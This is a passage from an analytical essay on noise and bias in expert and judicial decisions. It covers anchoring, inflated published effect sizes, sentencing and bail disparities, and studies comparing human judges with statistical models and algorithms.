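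These are good reasons for caution, but the evidence that realism weakens anchoring is thin. Bystranowski and colleagues expected anchoring to be stronger with summaries under 1,000 words and weaker with recordings of mock trials. In studies that used a control group, the average effect (d) was 0.55 for short summaries, 0.43 for longer texts and 1.10 for recordings. In studies that compared high and low numbers, the effect was nearly the same for all three formats. A competing number from the other side reduced the effect in the control-group studies but not in the high-low comparisons. Rachlinski and colleagues reported that asking judges to explain their decisions did not protect them from the influence of the television award.

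Real cases don't settle the question because it is hard to separate a number's influence from the information it carries. Lawyers ask for more when injuries are worse, so a correlation between demands and awards is weak evidence of anchoring. Paperwork mistakes provide a better test. In Maryland, errors on sentencing forms produced incorrect recommendations, and judges partly followed them. But judges are supposed to consider official recommendations, so this shows trust in the form more than susceptibility to irrelevant numbers. Shari Diamond and colleagues analyzed videotapes of real jury deliberations and concluded that the danger from lawyers' figures seemed overstated. Anchoring is well established in experiments, but the size of its effect on actual sentences is uncertain.

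### Why published effects run too large

The correction to the anchoring figures reflects a problem that affects every striking result in this debate. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it lies more than about two standard errors from zero. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, the standard error is large relative to the effect, so only an estimate well above the true effect can count as significant.

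Suppose roadworks outside a courthouse lower the approval rate by 0.3 percentage points, and a study estimates this effect with a standard error of 0.274 points. To be significant, the estimate must exceed 1.96 × 0.274, or 0.54 points, so an estimate equal to the true effect would not be significant.

If 1,000 teams ran this study, about 195 would get a significant result. Those 195 estimates would average 0.69 points, or 2.3 times the true effect. About one of the 195 teams would conclude that roadworks *raise* the approval rate. Anyone who read only the significant results would greatly overestimate the effect, even if every team had been honest and careful.

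Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor of 2.3 the exaggeration ratio. It is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. The ratio depends on the study's power, its chance of detecting the effect. The table gives the ratio at different levels of power, assuming unbiased, normally distributed estimates.

| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
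|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 | Under 0.1% |
| 2.0 | About 50% | 1.4 | Under 0.1% |
| 1.1 (the roadworks) | 19% | 2.3 | 0.6% |
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 8 | 19% |

Even a very large sample can be too small to detect an effect reliably. If judges approve 16 percent of requests and roadworks are under way during half of the cases, a standard error of 0.274 percentage points implies a sample of about 72,000 rulings. Reaching 80 percent power would require about 470,000 rulings.

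Flexible analysis adds to the exaggeration. Researchers have to decide which cases to exclude, which factors to adjust for and how to define the outcome. Suppose a team tries five versions and reports the largest effect. If the versions were independent and the true effect were zero, the largest estimate would average 1.16 standard errors above zero, or 0.32 points in the roadworks study. In practice the versions overlap, so the inflation is usually smaller. It can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher who expects an effect may find the version that shows it more convincing.

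Selective publication then hides the studies that would have corrected the impression. Journals prefer significant results, and researchers often don't write up the others.

### How much effects shrink when someone repeats the study

Large replication projects have measured the combined result of these processes. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports repeats of 100 published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 percent reported significant effects, compared with 36 percent of the replications. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

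Economics did somewhat better. In *Evaluating Replicability of Laboratory Experiments in Economics* (2016), Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 experiments and found a significant effect in the same direction in 11. The average replication effect was about two-thirds of the original. In 2018, Camerer and another team repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen succeeded, and the average effect was about half of the original.

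The largest replication project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), tested claims from 164 papers. About half of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

Effects shrank by half on average, but the reduction varied widely. In the 2018 project, the successful replications found effects about three-quarters of the original size, while effects in the failed replications averaged close to zero. Anchoring has replicated unusually well. When 36 groups of participants answered classic anchoring questions for the Many Labs project in 2014, the effects were larger than in the original study. The evidence is weaker that arbitrary numbers change what people will pay or accept for goods. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) reviewed 53 studies of this question in *Anchoring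 in Economics*. In this literature, strong early results were followed by weaker and less consistent ones.

The court studies follow a similar pattern. The effect in the parole study was d = 1.96 by Glöckner's calculation, compared with about 0.7 in newer rulings, though the two analyses treated deferrals differently. The temperature effect that Heyes and Saberian reported disappeared in a larger sample.

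### Discounting a single striking result

A reader can estimate the likely exaggeration from the standard error, which is the width of the 95 percent interval divided by 3.92, and a plausible size for the true effect. Gelman and Carlin insist that the plausible size come from outside the study, because power calculated from an overestimated effect will also be too high.

They illustrate the point with a study of 2,972 people, which reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research had found that factors like parents' age or birth order usually shift the share of girls by about 1 point or less. If the true effect of attractiveness were 1 point, a statistically significant result from this study would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign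 19 percent of the time.

The same calculation applies to the dice experiment. If the true effect is 0.62, the corrected average for high and low numbers in legal cases, an experiment with 52 people would reach significance about 60 percent of the time, and the significant estimates would average about 0.8. The dice experiment reported an effect of about that size, so its result is consistent with a true effect about a quarter smaller.

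Another method is to pull the estimate toward zero. If *s* is the standard error and *t* is the typical size of real effects of this kind, a reasonable estimate is:

discounted effect = reported effect × t² / (t² + s²)

The formula assumes that real effects follow a normal distribution around zero. In the Louisiana football study, an upset loss was reported to add 32 days to sentences, with a standard error of about 13. If such events typically change sentences by 10 days, the discounted effect is about 12 days. If 20 days is typical, it is about 22. Nobody knows the right value of *t*, and a reader who thinks judges are easily swayed will choose a higher one. But the formula shows how much of the conclusion comes from the study and how much from what the reader already believed. It doesn't account for flexible analysis, so a result that depends on an unplanned exclusion or subgroup deserves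 a further discount.

### Can many inflated studies add up to good evidence?

Defenders of the argument from noisy judgment can reply that their case does not depend on any single study, because even if each reported effect is exaggerated, a dozen results about hunger, heat, football and dice could hardly all be flukes.

Averaging does not remove an error that all the studies share. Suppose ten teams publish significant results on the roadworks, all in the expected direction. Their estimates will average 0.69 if the true effect is 0.3 points and 0.64 if it is zero. The published average is therefore almost useless for telling a small effect from none, although a naive combination of the ten studies would put the effect far from zero. Something close to this happened in research on ego depletion, where the sizable average effect in published experiments almost vanished in the preregistered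 replication.

The number of published successes is some evidence of a true effect. With no true effect, only one study in 40 would reach significance in the expected direction, so ten published successes would imply about 400 attempts, and it is hard to believe that 390 failures went unpublished. With a true effect of 0.3 points, about 50 attempts would be enough. But if each team could choose among five independent analyses, ten successes would require only about 84 attempts even with no true effect. The number of successes is therefore much stronger evidence when researchers fixed their analyses in advance.

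The reply succeeds for anchoring, because the effect has appeared in many laboratories, in large replications and after corrections for missing studies. It is weaker for the wider list of influences, because studies of heat and football do not test the same claim. The findings also differ in direction, since fasting judges and asylum judges late in a sequence became more lenient. Together, such studies make it very likely that irrelevant factors sometimes sway judges, which is enough for premise 1 unless it also requires the effects to be a certain size.

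A better version of the reply is that many small influences could add up to a large one. When influences are independent, their squared effects add. In the earlier example, the judge's squared noise was 16, and an influence that moved ratings up or down by half a point contributed 0.25. Twenty such influences would contribute 5, nearly a third of the total, and 64 would account for all of it. Listing influences one at a time is a poor way to find out whether there are that many. If they vary from day to day, their combined effect will appear in occasion noise, which researchers can measure directly.

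## How much experts disagree, and how much of it is error

Most of the evidence on noise in expert judgment concerns disagreement between people rather than occasion noise. It comes from experiments in which many experts judge the same case and from courts that assign real cases to judges at random.

| Design | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Many experts judge the same case | All disagreement about that case | Whether the disagreement is lasting or would change on another day |
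| A court assigns cases to judges at random | Differences in average severity | Disagreements that cancel out in a judge's average |
| One expert judges the same case twice | Occasion noise | Disagreement between experts |

### Fifty judges and the same twenty defendants

In the spring of 1974, fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same defendants on paper. Partridge and Eldridge (1974) ran the experiment for *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* at the request of the judges, who wanted to know how much they disagreed. Each judge received presentence reports, which probation officers prepare on an offender's crime and background. Twenty were real reports with identifying details changed, chosen to represent the courts' ordinary cases.

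In an extortion case, sentences ranged from 3 years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Sentences for a bank robber ranged from 5 to 18 years. In both cases, at least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six gave 5 years or less, so the ranges were not due to a few eccentric judges. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison.

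Parole would have narrowed some of these gaps. In the extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years, but the minimum time before the defendant could be paroled ranged from one year to six years and eight months. Parole could not help a defendant who went to prison when another judge would have chosen probation.

The experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement, because judges may take less care over a sentence that nobody will serve. Partridge and Eldridge checked for this in eight cases of kinds that nearly all the judges knew well, where habit should have made up for any lack of care. The sentences varied about as much as in the other twelve, even among judges with more than five years on the bench. The experiment also left out one real source of disparity, because probation officers may describe similar defendants differently, and here every judge read the same report.

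Few of the judges were consistently harsh or lenient. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the sentences in 13 of the cases from 1 (most severe) to 50 (least severe). One judge with an average rank of 27 gave the lightest sentence in one case and the second heaviest in another. If the ranks had been random, about 27 of the 50 judges would have averaged within three places of the middle, and 29 did. Only three judges stayed near one end of the ranking throughout. The published averages imply that consistent differences in severity between judges explain only about a tenth of the variation in rank.

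Most of the disagreement was therefore pattern noise or occasion noise, but the experiment cannot separate them because no judge saw the same case twice. Partridge and Eldridge thought the results were consistent with the idea that "each judge could give a rational and consistent explanation of his sentences," though the explanations would have to differ from judge to judge.

### Where the disagreement comes from

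A larger study found more of the lasting kind of disagreement. For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited federal judges across the country in late 1979 and asked them to sentence sixteen invented offenders. A card gave seven facts about each offender, including the offense (bank robbery or fraud), the criminal record and whether the offender had pleaded guilty. The main analysis covers 208 judges.

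The average prison term was seven years. Differences between the offenders accounted for 45 percent of the variation in prison time, and differences in the judges' average severity accounted for 21 percent. Most of the remaining 34 percent came from judges reacting differently to the same facts. Disagreement about identical cases made up as much as 55 percent of the variation. In Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein describe what appears to be the same study and put the gap between two randomly chosen judges at 3.5 years.

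The judges disagreed especially about how much worse bank robbery is than fraud, and about how much a criminal record should count. Each judge sentenced eight robbers and eight fraudsters, so a momentary lapse is unlikely to explain a difference in how a judge treated the two groups. But each judge gave all sixteen sentences in a single interview. A judge who was irritable that day might have been harsh on everybody, and the analysis would have counted the bad mood as lasting severity.

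Seven facts are also far fewer than a judge has in court, and the judges might have disagreed less if they had known more. Clancy and colleagues doubt this, because earlier research suggested that people who make sentencing and parole decisions rarely use more than about five facts or groups of facts. They still describe their percentages as indicators of disagreement rather than precise measures of disparity in real sentences. Both sentencing studies predate the federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987, so neither measures how much federal judges disagree today.

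### Underwriters and peer reviewers

Kahneman's interest in noise began with an experiment at an insurance company. About 50 underwriters read realistic cases about insuring financial firms against fraud and put a dollar value on each, he recalled in remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). The experiment measured noise as the difference between two underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. For example, premiums of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by 55 percent of their $10,000 average.

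*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55 percent among underwriters and 43 percent among the adjusters who decide how much to pay on a claim. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10 percent.

Before the book came out, Kahneman and three colleagues had published similar figures in an article that Collins describes in *Noise*. The article covered ten kinds of decision at two financial firms. Two employees differed by an average of 48 percent at one firm and 60 percent at the other. More experienced employees did not appear to be less noisy, and Partridge and Eldridge had found the same among judges.

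Kahneman and his co-authors did not name the insurer and do not appear to have published the data, so readers have to take the numbers on trust. They cannot check how typical the cases were, or whether the underwriters would normally have consulted a colleague before quoting a price. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, agrees that the subject is important but criticizes the book for basing its recommendations on "a selective and uncritical review of an often weak literature," giving a study of calorie labels as his example. The audits are less open to this objection because they only count disagreements and do not depend on a psychological theory.

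Peer review provides better-documented evidence. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26 percent. Each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so one committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35 percent of the papers. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23 percent.

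Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 program, later compared the reviewers' scores with how often other researchers cited the papers. Higher scores predicted more citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. The reviewers could apparently recognize a weak paper but could not tell a good one from a very good one. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but this suggests that much of the disagreement about the better papers was error rather than a difference in taste.

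### When courts assign cases at random

Experiments with hypothetical cases leave some doubt about what judges do when the defendant is real. Court records show real rulings, but two judges rarely decide the same case. Random assignment partly solves this problem because, over hundreds of cases, every judge should receive about the same mix of strong and weak ones. A large difference in their average rulings must then come from the judges.

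The best-known figures come from US asylum cases. In 2007 Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5 percent chance of asylum with one judge and an 88 percent chance with another in the same building. Peter (2021) repeats these figures in *Noise*, a review of Kahneman's book, to show how much the choice of judge can matter. If the two judges heard comparable applicants, they would have disagreed about at least 83 percent of them.

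But these two judges were the extremes of a large group, and the gap between the highest and lowest tends to widen as a study includes more judges. The gap of more than 20 percentage points between asylum judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles better shows how much the choice of judge usually matters. Some of that gap may also come from differences between cities, whose immigration courts hear different kinds of applicants.

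Comparing judges' average rulings reveals only level noise, since judges who disagree about particular kinds of case can still have the same average. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, who studied federal sentencing, therefore regard the differences that random assignment reveals as only the "tip of the iceberg." If the judges in the 1974 experiment were typical, most of the disagreement between judges doesn't show up in their averages.

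Studies without random assignment have to compare judges on similar cases. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations Documented In Federal Sentencing* analyzed more than 370,000 federal cases from fiscal years 2007 to 2011. In many districts, a judge's typical sentence was very different from colleagues' typical sentence for similar crimes. These data are more recent than the sentencing experiments and describe real punishments, but the analysis could match cases only on their recorded details.

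### The same expert twice

When an expert answers the same question differently on two occasions, their training, values and information are the same each time, so the inconsistency is hard to defend as a difference of opinion.

Collins reports that when pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsy twice, the correlation between their two readings was 0.63. Kahneman's article gives 0.61, but Collins thinks this misreports the original study. A correlation of 1 would mean the first reading perfectly predicted the second. When software programmers estimated the same project twice, the correlation was 0.7, and their two estimates differed by a median of 71 percent.

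Suppose a pathologist's scores have a variance of 100 across all the slides. If the errors in the two readings are unrelated and equally large, 0.63 means that 63 of that variance stays the same between readings and 37 is occasion noise. The occasion noise then has a standard deviation of about 6 points (the square root of 37), compared with 10 points for the scores as a whole.

The correlation also depends on how much the slides differ. If they varied enough to raise the stable part to 126, the same occasion noise would give a correlation of 126/163, or 0.77. The pathologists' result therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another task, or even another set of slides. It may also understate their inconsistency, because anyone who recognized a slide could have repeated the earlier score.

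The pathologists' occasion noise was large, but it need not have come from something like hunger. When a slide is on the border between two grades, a pathologist may choose either one, depending on which part of the slide they notice first.

### Bail hearings in Harris County

In an August 2026 study, *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, researchers at Duke University and South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University tried to measure judges' consistency from records of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Since a legal settlement in 2019, the county has automatically released most people accused of misdemeanors. In more serious misdemeanor cases, a magistrate hears from the prosecutor and a public defender, then chooses between a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and a secured bond, which requires payment. The study covers 22,361 cases from 2020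 to 2025, in which 21 magistrates granted personal bonds 17.5 percent of the time.

The researchers began by looking for decisions that did not fit a magistrate's usual practice:

1. For each magistrate, they used a computer to find every small decision tree that predicted the magistrate's rulings about as well as the best one. A decision tree is a short series of questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 and has missed court before.
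2. They picked out the decisions that none of a magistrate's trees predicted correctly. These "unexplainable" cases made up about 18 percent of the total, and between 2 and 33 percent for individual magistrates.
3. They read the hearing records for a sample of 100 of them.

All 100 had an explanation missing from the data. In some, a clerical error had put the wrong decision in the database, as when someone had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond. In others, the magistrate knew about charges or time in custody in another county. The rest depended on details that came out at the hearing. For example, two men faced the same class of family-assault charge, but only the one whose attack was much less violent got a personal bond.

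A departure from a formula, then, may not be noise. A researcher with only the database would have judged almost a fifth of these decisions erratic. But the sample does not prove that the decisions were sound. A magistrate who writes down a reason may have decided on other grounds, and most files contain some detail that could justify either outcome. The researchers did not report reading a sample of predictable cases for comparison. If those files also mentioned unusual violence or charges elsewhere, such facts would do less to explain the unpredictable decisions.

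The researchers then removed the unexplainable cases and fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85 percent of the rulings. These figures overstate the magistrates' consistency because the researchers had already taken out the rulings that fit worst. For one magistrate, the best tree was right 66 percent of the time before the removal, and the new tree was right 92 percent afterward.

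Age mattered for all 21 magistrates and the number of previous warrants for 19, but they gave these facts different weights. According to their trees, two of the magistrates would disagree on 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger. This figure is a prediction, since no defendant appeared before both.

To compare actual rulings, the researchers matched a case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. In judging similarity, they gave the most weight to features such as the type of offense and the defendant's age. Similar cases had the same outcome 76 percent of the time when one magistrate decided both, but about 55 percent when two magistrates did.

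The paper describes 55 percent agreement as close to random guessing, which would be true if magistrates granted personal bonds to half of defendants. They granted them to only 17.5 percent. Two magistrates who each chose that share of defendants at random would agree 71 percent of the time (0.175² + 0.825²), because both would usually say no. Even if they never chose the same person, they would agree 65 percent of the time. Agreement could be as low as 55 percent only if personal bonds were much more common in the compared cases than in the full set. This is possible because the study drew about 1,000 comparisons for every pair of magistrates, so a generous magistrate with few cases counted as much as a strict one with many.

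The gap between 76 and 55 percent is more informative than either figure alone, because unrecorded facts, such as the violence of an assault, should reduce agreement about equally whether one magistrate or two decided the cases, provided that all the magistrates heard a similar mix. The gap therefore suggests real differences between the magistrates. But it is probably too large, because the researchers had removed the cases in which magistrates departed from their own patterns. This made each magistrate look more consistent and may have made them look less like their colleagues.

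### A football result compared with the choice of judge

Chen and Loecher found that immigration judges granted 1.4 percentage points more asylum petitions after their city's football team won than after it lost. To compare this with the effect of being assigned one judge rather than another, suppose that half of all rulings follow a win and half follow a loss. This overstates football's effect, since most rulings do not follow a game. The grant rate is then 0.7 points above its average half the time and 0.7 points below it the other half, which adds 0.7², or 0.49, to the variance.

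If judges' grant rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance between judges is 10², or 100, and the football result adds only about 0.5 percent as much. Shroff and Vamvourellis measured a standard deviation close to 10 points for bail decisions in a large American city, but that figure is probably too low for asylum judges. In a normal distribution, a gap of 20 points between the 25th and 75th percentiles implies a standard deviation of about 15 points, or a variance of 225. Football then adds about 0.2 percent as much variance as the choice of judge.

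The contrast is similar in criminal sentencing. Chen and Loecher found that the share of federal defendants sentenced to prison fell by 0.6 percentage points after a football win. On the same generous assumption, this adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the variance. If 80 percent of defendants go to prison, the decision's total variance is 80 × 20, or 1,600, so football accounts for less than 0.01 percent of it. Clancy and colleagues found that differences in how readily judges chose prison accounted for 10 percent of the variation in that decision. Some of that 10 percent is chance, because each judge decided only sixteen cases. The cases were also invented, but the gap is more than a thousandfold, and no plausible correction would close it.

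These comparisons count only level noise. Judges also disagree about particular kinds of case, so football accounts for an even smaller share of all noise. Twenty independent influences, each as large as the football effect in asylum cases, would add only about 10 to the variance, while differences between judges add at least 100. The evidence that experts disagree therefore supports premise 2 much more strongly than the evidence that they are sometimes tired, hungry or disappointed.

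### When is disagreement an error?

Disagreement must involve error when a question has one correct answer, such as what stage of disease a biopsy shows or how much a policy will cost the insurer on average. If two underwriters quote very different premiums for the same risk, at least one of them has misjudged it. Mean squared error equals squared bias plus squared noise, so it cannot be smaller than the squared noise. A noise audit in insurance therefore gives a minimum for the underwriters' error, even though nobody knows the correct premiums.

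A bail decision combines a prediction with a value judgment. Suppose two magistrates agree that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing court. One detains people when the risk is above 20 percent, and the other only when it is above 60 percent. They will make opposite decisions even though they agree about the risk. The stricter magistrate thinks it is worse to release someone who absconds, and the other thinks it is worse to jail someone who would have come back. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that choosing such a threshold is a normative question, which better predictions cannot settle.

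Doctors, too, may weigh mistakes differently from one another. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) gives the example of an oncologist who consistently marks a larger area for radiation than a colleague does. The larger area exposes more healthy tissue but is less likely to miss part of the tumor. The two doctors may see the same tumor and disagree about which risk to take. Unlike the magistrates, they could in principle find out which policy is better for patients.

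Clancy and colleagues found signs that values matter in sentencing. They asked judges what each sentence was meant to achieve, such as deterring others, rehabilitating the offender or keeping a dangerous person off the streets. A majority chose the same aim in only three of the sixteen cases. In many cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave the longest terms, and those who wanted rehabilitation gave the shortest. The judges stated their aims after choosing the sentence, so some may have picked an aim that fit the sentence they had already chosen.

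In a separate analysis of 116 judges, opinions about punishment, politics and region together explained about 40 percent of the differences in average prison time. That figure is probably too high, because the method selected the factors that best fit the data, but the judges' beliefs likely have some influence. A judge who acts on a considered view of punishment has not made the same kind of mistake as a pathologist who misreads a slide.

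Missing information can also make sound decisions look inconsistent, as it did in Harris County, but only when researchers match cases by their recorded details. It cannot account for the disagreement in the sentencing experiments, where every judge read the same file. It also cannot easily explain large differences between judges who receive their cases at random, because unrecorded facts should be about equally common in each judge's caseload. Some of these judges may still learn more than others, for example by asking about a defendant's mental health.

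The remaining variation is noise in the strict sense, caused by inattention, mood, the order in which facts come to mind, and chance. Judges have no reason to defend it, but nobody has measured how large it is in sentencing. Estimating it would require giving judges the same realistic case several months apart, mixed in with enough others that they do not recognize it. The results from pathologists and programmers suggest it could be substantial.

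These distinctions may not matter to a defendant. If one judge would give him two years and another seven, and the court assigns judges by lot, his sentence depends on chance, whether the judges differ in philosophy or in how well they slept. Partridge and Eldridge likewise defined disparity as a departure from the principle that a sentence should not depend on which judge the defendant gets. Sibony and Sunstein suggest that a typical gap of 3.5 years could violate equal treatment under the law.

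The reply is persuasive as a point about fairness, because defendants do not choose their judge's philosophy and no legislature voted for fifty different ones. People can reasonably disagree about how much variation is tolerable. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* argues that judges need enough discretion to respond to the individual case, and that a difference between judges does not by itself prove unwarranted disparity. But it is hard to justify different sentences for identical cases by the need to respond to the individual case.

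The lottery argument does not show that uniform sentences would be better. A court could end the lottery by giving every defendant the sentence its harshest judge would choose. Punishment would no longer depend on which judge a defendant drew, but most defendants would serve longer terms, and the court would have settled the judges' disagreement about punishment by adopting the most severe view. Any uniform system, whether a table of sentences or an AI model, must also be based on some view about punishment.

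## Whether algorithms and AI models judge more accurately than people

Disagreement among experts sets a minimum for their error, but a perfectly consistent machine can still be less accurate than they are. Testing Premise 3 therefore requires having people and machines predict the same outcomes, then comparing both sets of predictions with what happened. Psychologists were making such comparisons before they had computers.

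### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals' predictions with those from a formula or a table of past results. The predicted outcomes included success in training, recovery from mental illness and reoffending on parole. In all but one study, the formula or table was about as accurate as the professionals or more accurate.

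In 2000, William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between formulas and professionals using 136 studies. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the professionals did substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The professionals' experience did not change the pattern, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material.

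Meehl also described the kind of case in which a professional should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. However, people make such exceptions too often, and each mistaken one reduces accuracy.

A formula can beat an expert by being consistent or by weighting the facts better. Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) separated these two advantages. Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had classified 861 psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality-test scores. For each clinician, he fitted a formula to imitate that clinician's judgments, the kind of model Kahneman cited in support of algorithms. In 1979 Robyn Dawes compared these imitations with several other formulas for the same patients.

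| Judge | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, on average | 0.28 |
| Formulas that imitated the clinicians | 0.31 |
| Formulas with random weights in the right direction | 0.30 |
| A formula that weighted every score equally | 0.34 |
| A formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

Removing the clinicians' inconsistency raised the correlation by 0.03, and fitting the weights to the diagnoses raised it by a further 0.15. The clinicians' own weights were hardly better than random ones. Most of the improvement in this example came from learning what predicts the diagnosis, which requires a record of the diagnoses.

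How much of an algorithm's advantage comes from removing noise varies by task. Dawes reports that when students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, a model that only imitated their predictions raised the correlation with actual grades from 0.33 to 0.50. Removing noise can therefore improve accuracy a great deal, but the gain has to be measured for each task.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

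When a judge rules on pretrial release, the ruling often prevents researchers from learning whether it was correct. If the judge releases a defendant who then misses court, the mistake is recorded, but if she jails someone who would have come back, the mistake can't be observed. This is called the selective labels problem, because outcomes are seen only for some decisions. A clinician's diagnosis doesn't create this problem, since researchers can still learn what was wrong with the patient.

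Jailed defendants may be riskier than released ones with the same record. Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the database. A judge releases 80 of them and jails 20 who seem evasive. Of those released, 8 miss court, or 10 percent. A researcher who applies that rate to the other 20 will predict 10 missed dates in total if a program releases everybody. But if the judge read the 20 correctly and half of them would have fled, the true number is 18. The researcher would underestimate the risk of using the program because the judge had already jailed people whose risk did not show in the data.

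Researchers can get around this problem when cases are randomly assigned to judges. Angelova and colleagues, whose study of bail overrides found that most judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled, compared judges who released different shares of similar defendants. If 10 percent of defendants misbehave when a judge releases 80 percent of them, and 11 percent do when another releases 90 percent, extending the trend gives about 12 percent for a judge who releases everyone. The method needs some very lenient judges, because otherwise the trend has to be extended too far beyond the data.

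A second difficulty is that decision-makers may want something other than an accurate prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. For example, a judge may imprison a low-risk offender to punish a terrible crime. Comparing the sentence with the offender's later conduct would then test a prediction the judge was not trying to make. Bail decisions are a better test because the law directs judges to consider mainly whether the defendant will return to court or commit another offense.

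### The New York bail study

The best-known comparison of judges and an algorithm is Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used several hundred thousand bail decisions from New York City between 2008 and 2013, and worked in four steps:

1. They trained a model on defendants whom judges had released, to predict who would miss a court date. It used the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race. The model combined many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it.
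2. They used the model to score other defendants, whose outcomes it had not seen.
3. They compared it with judges of different severity. Because the courts assigned cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges saw a similar mix of people.
4. They simulated what would happen if the model decided every case.

The third step largely avoids the problem of selective labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 15 miss court, while strict judges release 80, of whom 12 miss court. The strict judges jail ten more people and prevent three missed court dates. Suppose instead that a model ranks the 90 defendants released by the lenient judges, and the ten with the highest predicted risk are jailed. Because the lenient judges released all ten, court records show how many of them missed court. If six did, using the model would prevent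 twice as many missed dates as the strict judges did, with the same number of people in jail.

This comparison can show only how the model would make lenient judges' decisions stricter. To simulate the model's decisions for all defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to estimate how those jailed even by lenient judges would have behaved if released. They first assumed that these defendants would have behaved like similar people who had been released, then repeated the simulation with more pessimistic assumptions.

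The model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. A city could not have achieved both reductions in full. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, which covers forgetful defendants as well as fugitives. The judges jailed about 26 of every 100 defendants, and about 11 of every 100 missed court. The model could have cut missed court dates to between 8 and 9 per 100 while jailing the same number of people, or jailed about 15 per 100 with the same number of missed dates.

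Judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48 percent. They paid too much attention to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of a minor offense and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The extra defendants whom stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of risk, not just from the riskiest of those whom more lenient judges released.

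Kleinberg and colleagues also in effect repeated Goldberg's experiment by training a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. This model prevented more crime than the judges did. It gave too much weight to the current charge, as they did, but a defendant's demeanor and the judge's mood could not affect its predictions. On balance, the judges' departures from their usual practice made their decisions worse.

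That finding is good evidence that noise harms bail decisions, but the pattern with the current charge is evidence of an error judges share, which would remain even if they decided consistently. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, lists inconsistency and mistaken prediction as separate failings in a later paper on criminal justice.

The main doubt is whether judges had good reasons that the simulation ignored. A judge might, for example, release a man with a job because he would lose it if jailed. The gains remained after checks for employment and marital status, and the model could achieve them while reducing racial disparities. But no check can account for reasons that nobody recorded, and the results are only simulated, since no New York court handed its decisions to the model.

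### Mistakes that no preference explains

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) studied the same courts to find out whether judges predict badly or merely have different priorities. Rambachan had developed a test for this that makes weaker assumptions about what judges want.

Suppose a judge jails people from one group and releases people from another, and 45 percent of those she releases miss court. Based on the records of more lenient judges, at most 30 percent of those she jailed would have missed court, even on the most pessimistic assumption. No degree of strictness explains jailing the safer group and releasing the riskier one. A very strict judge would have jailed both, and a very lenient one would have released both. The only remaining defense is that she cares about some other difference between the groups, so the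 test has to specify which differences she may legitimately consider.

By this test, at least 20 percent of the New York judges made systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. The true share may be higher, because a judge who predicts poorly can still pass if some preference the test allows could explain the mistakes.

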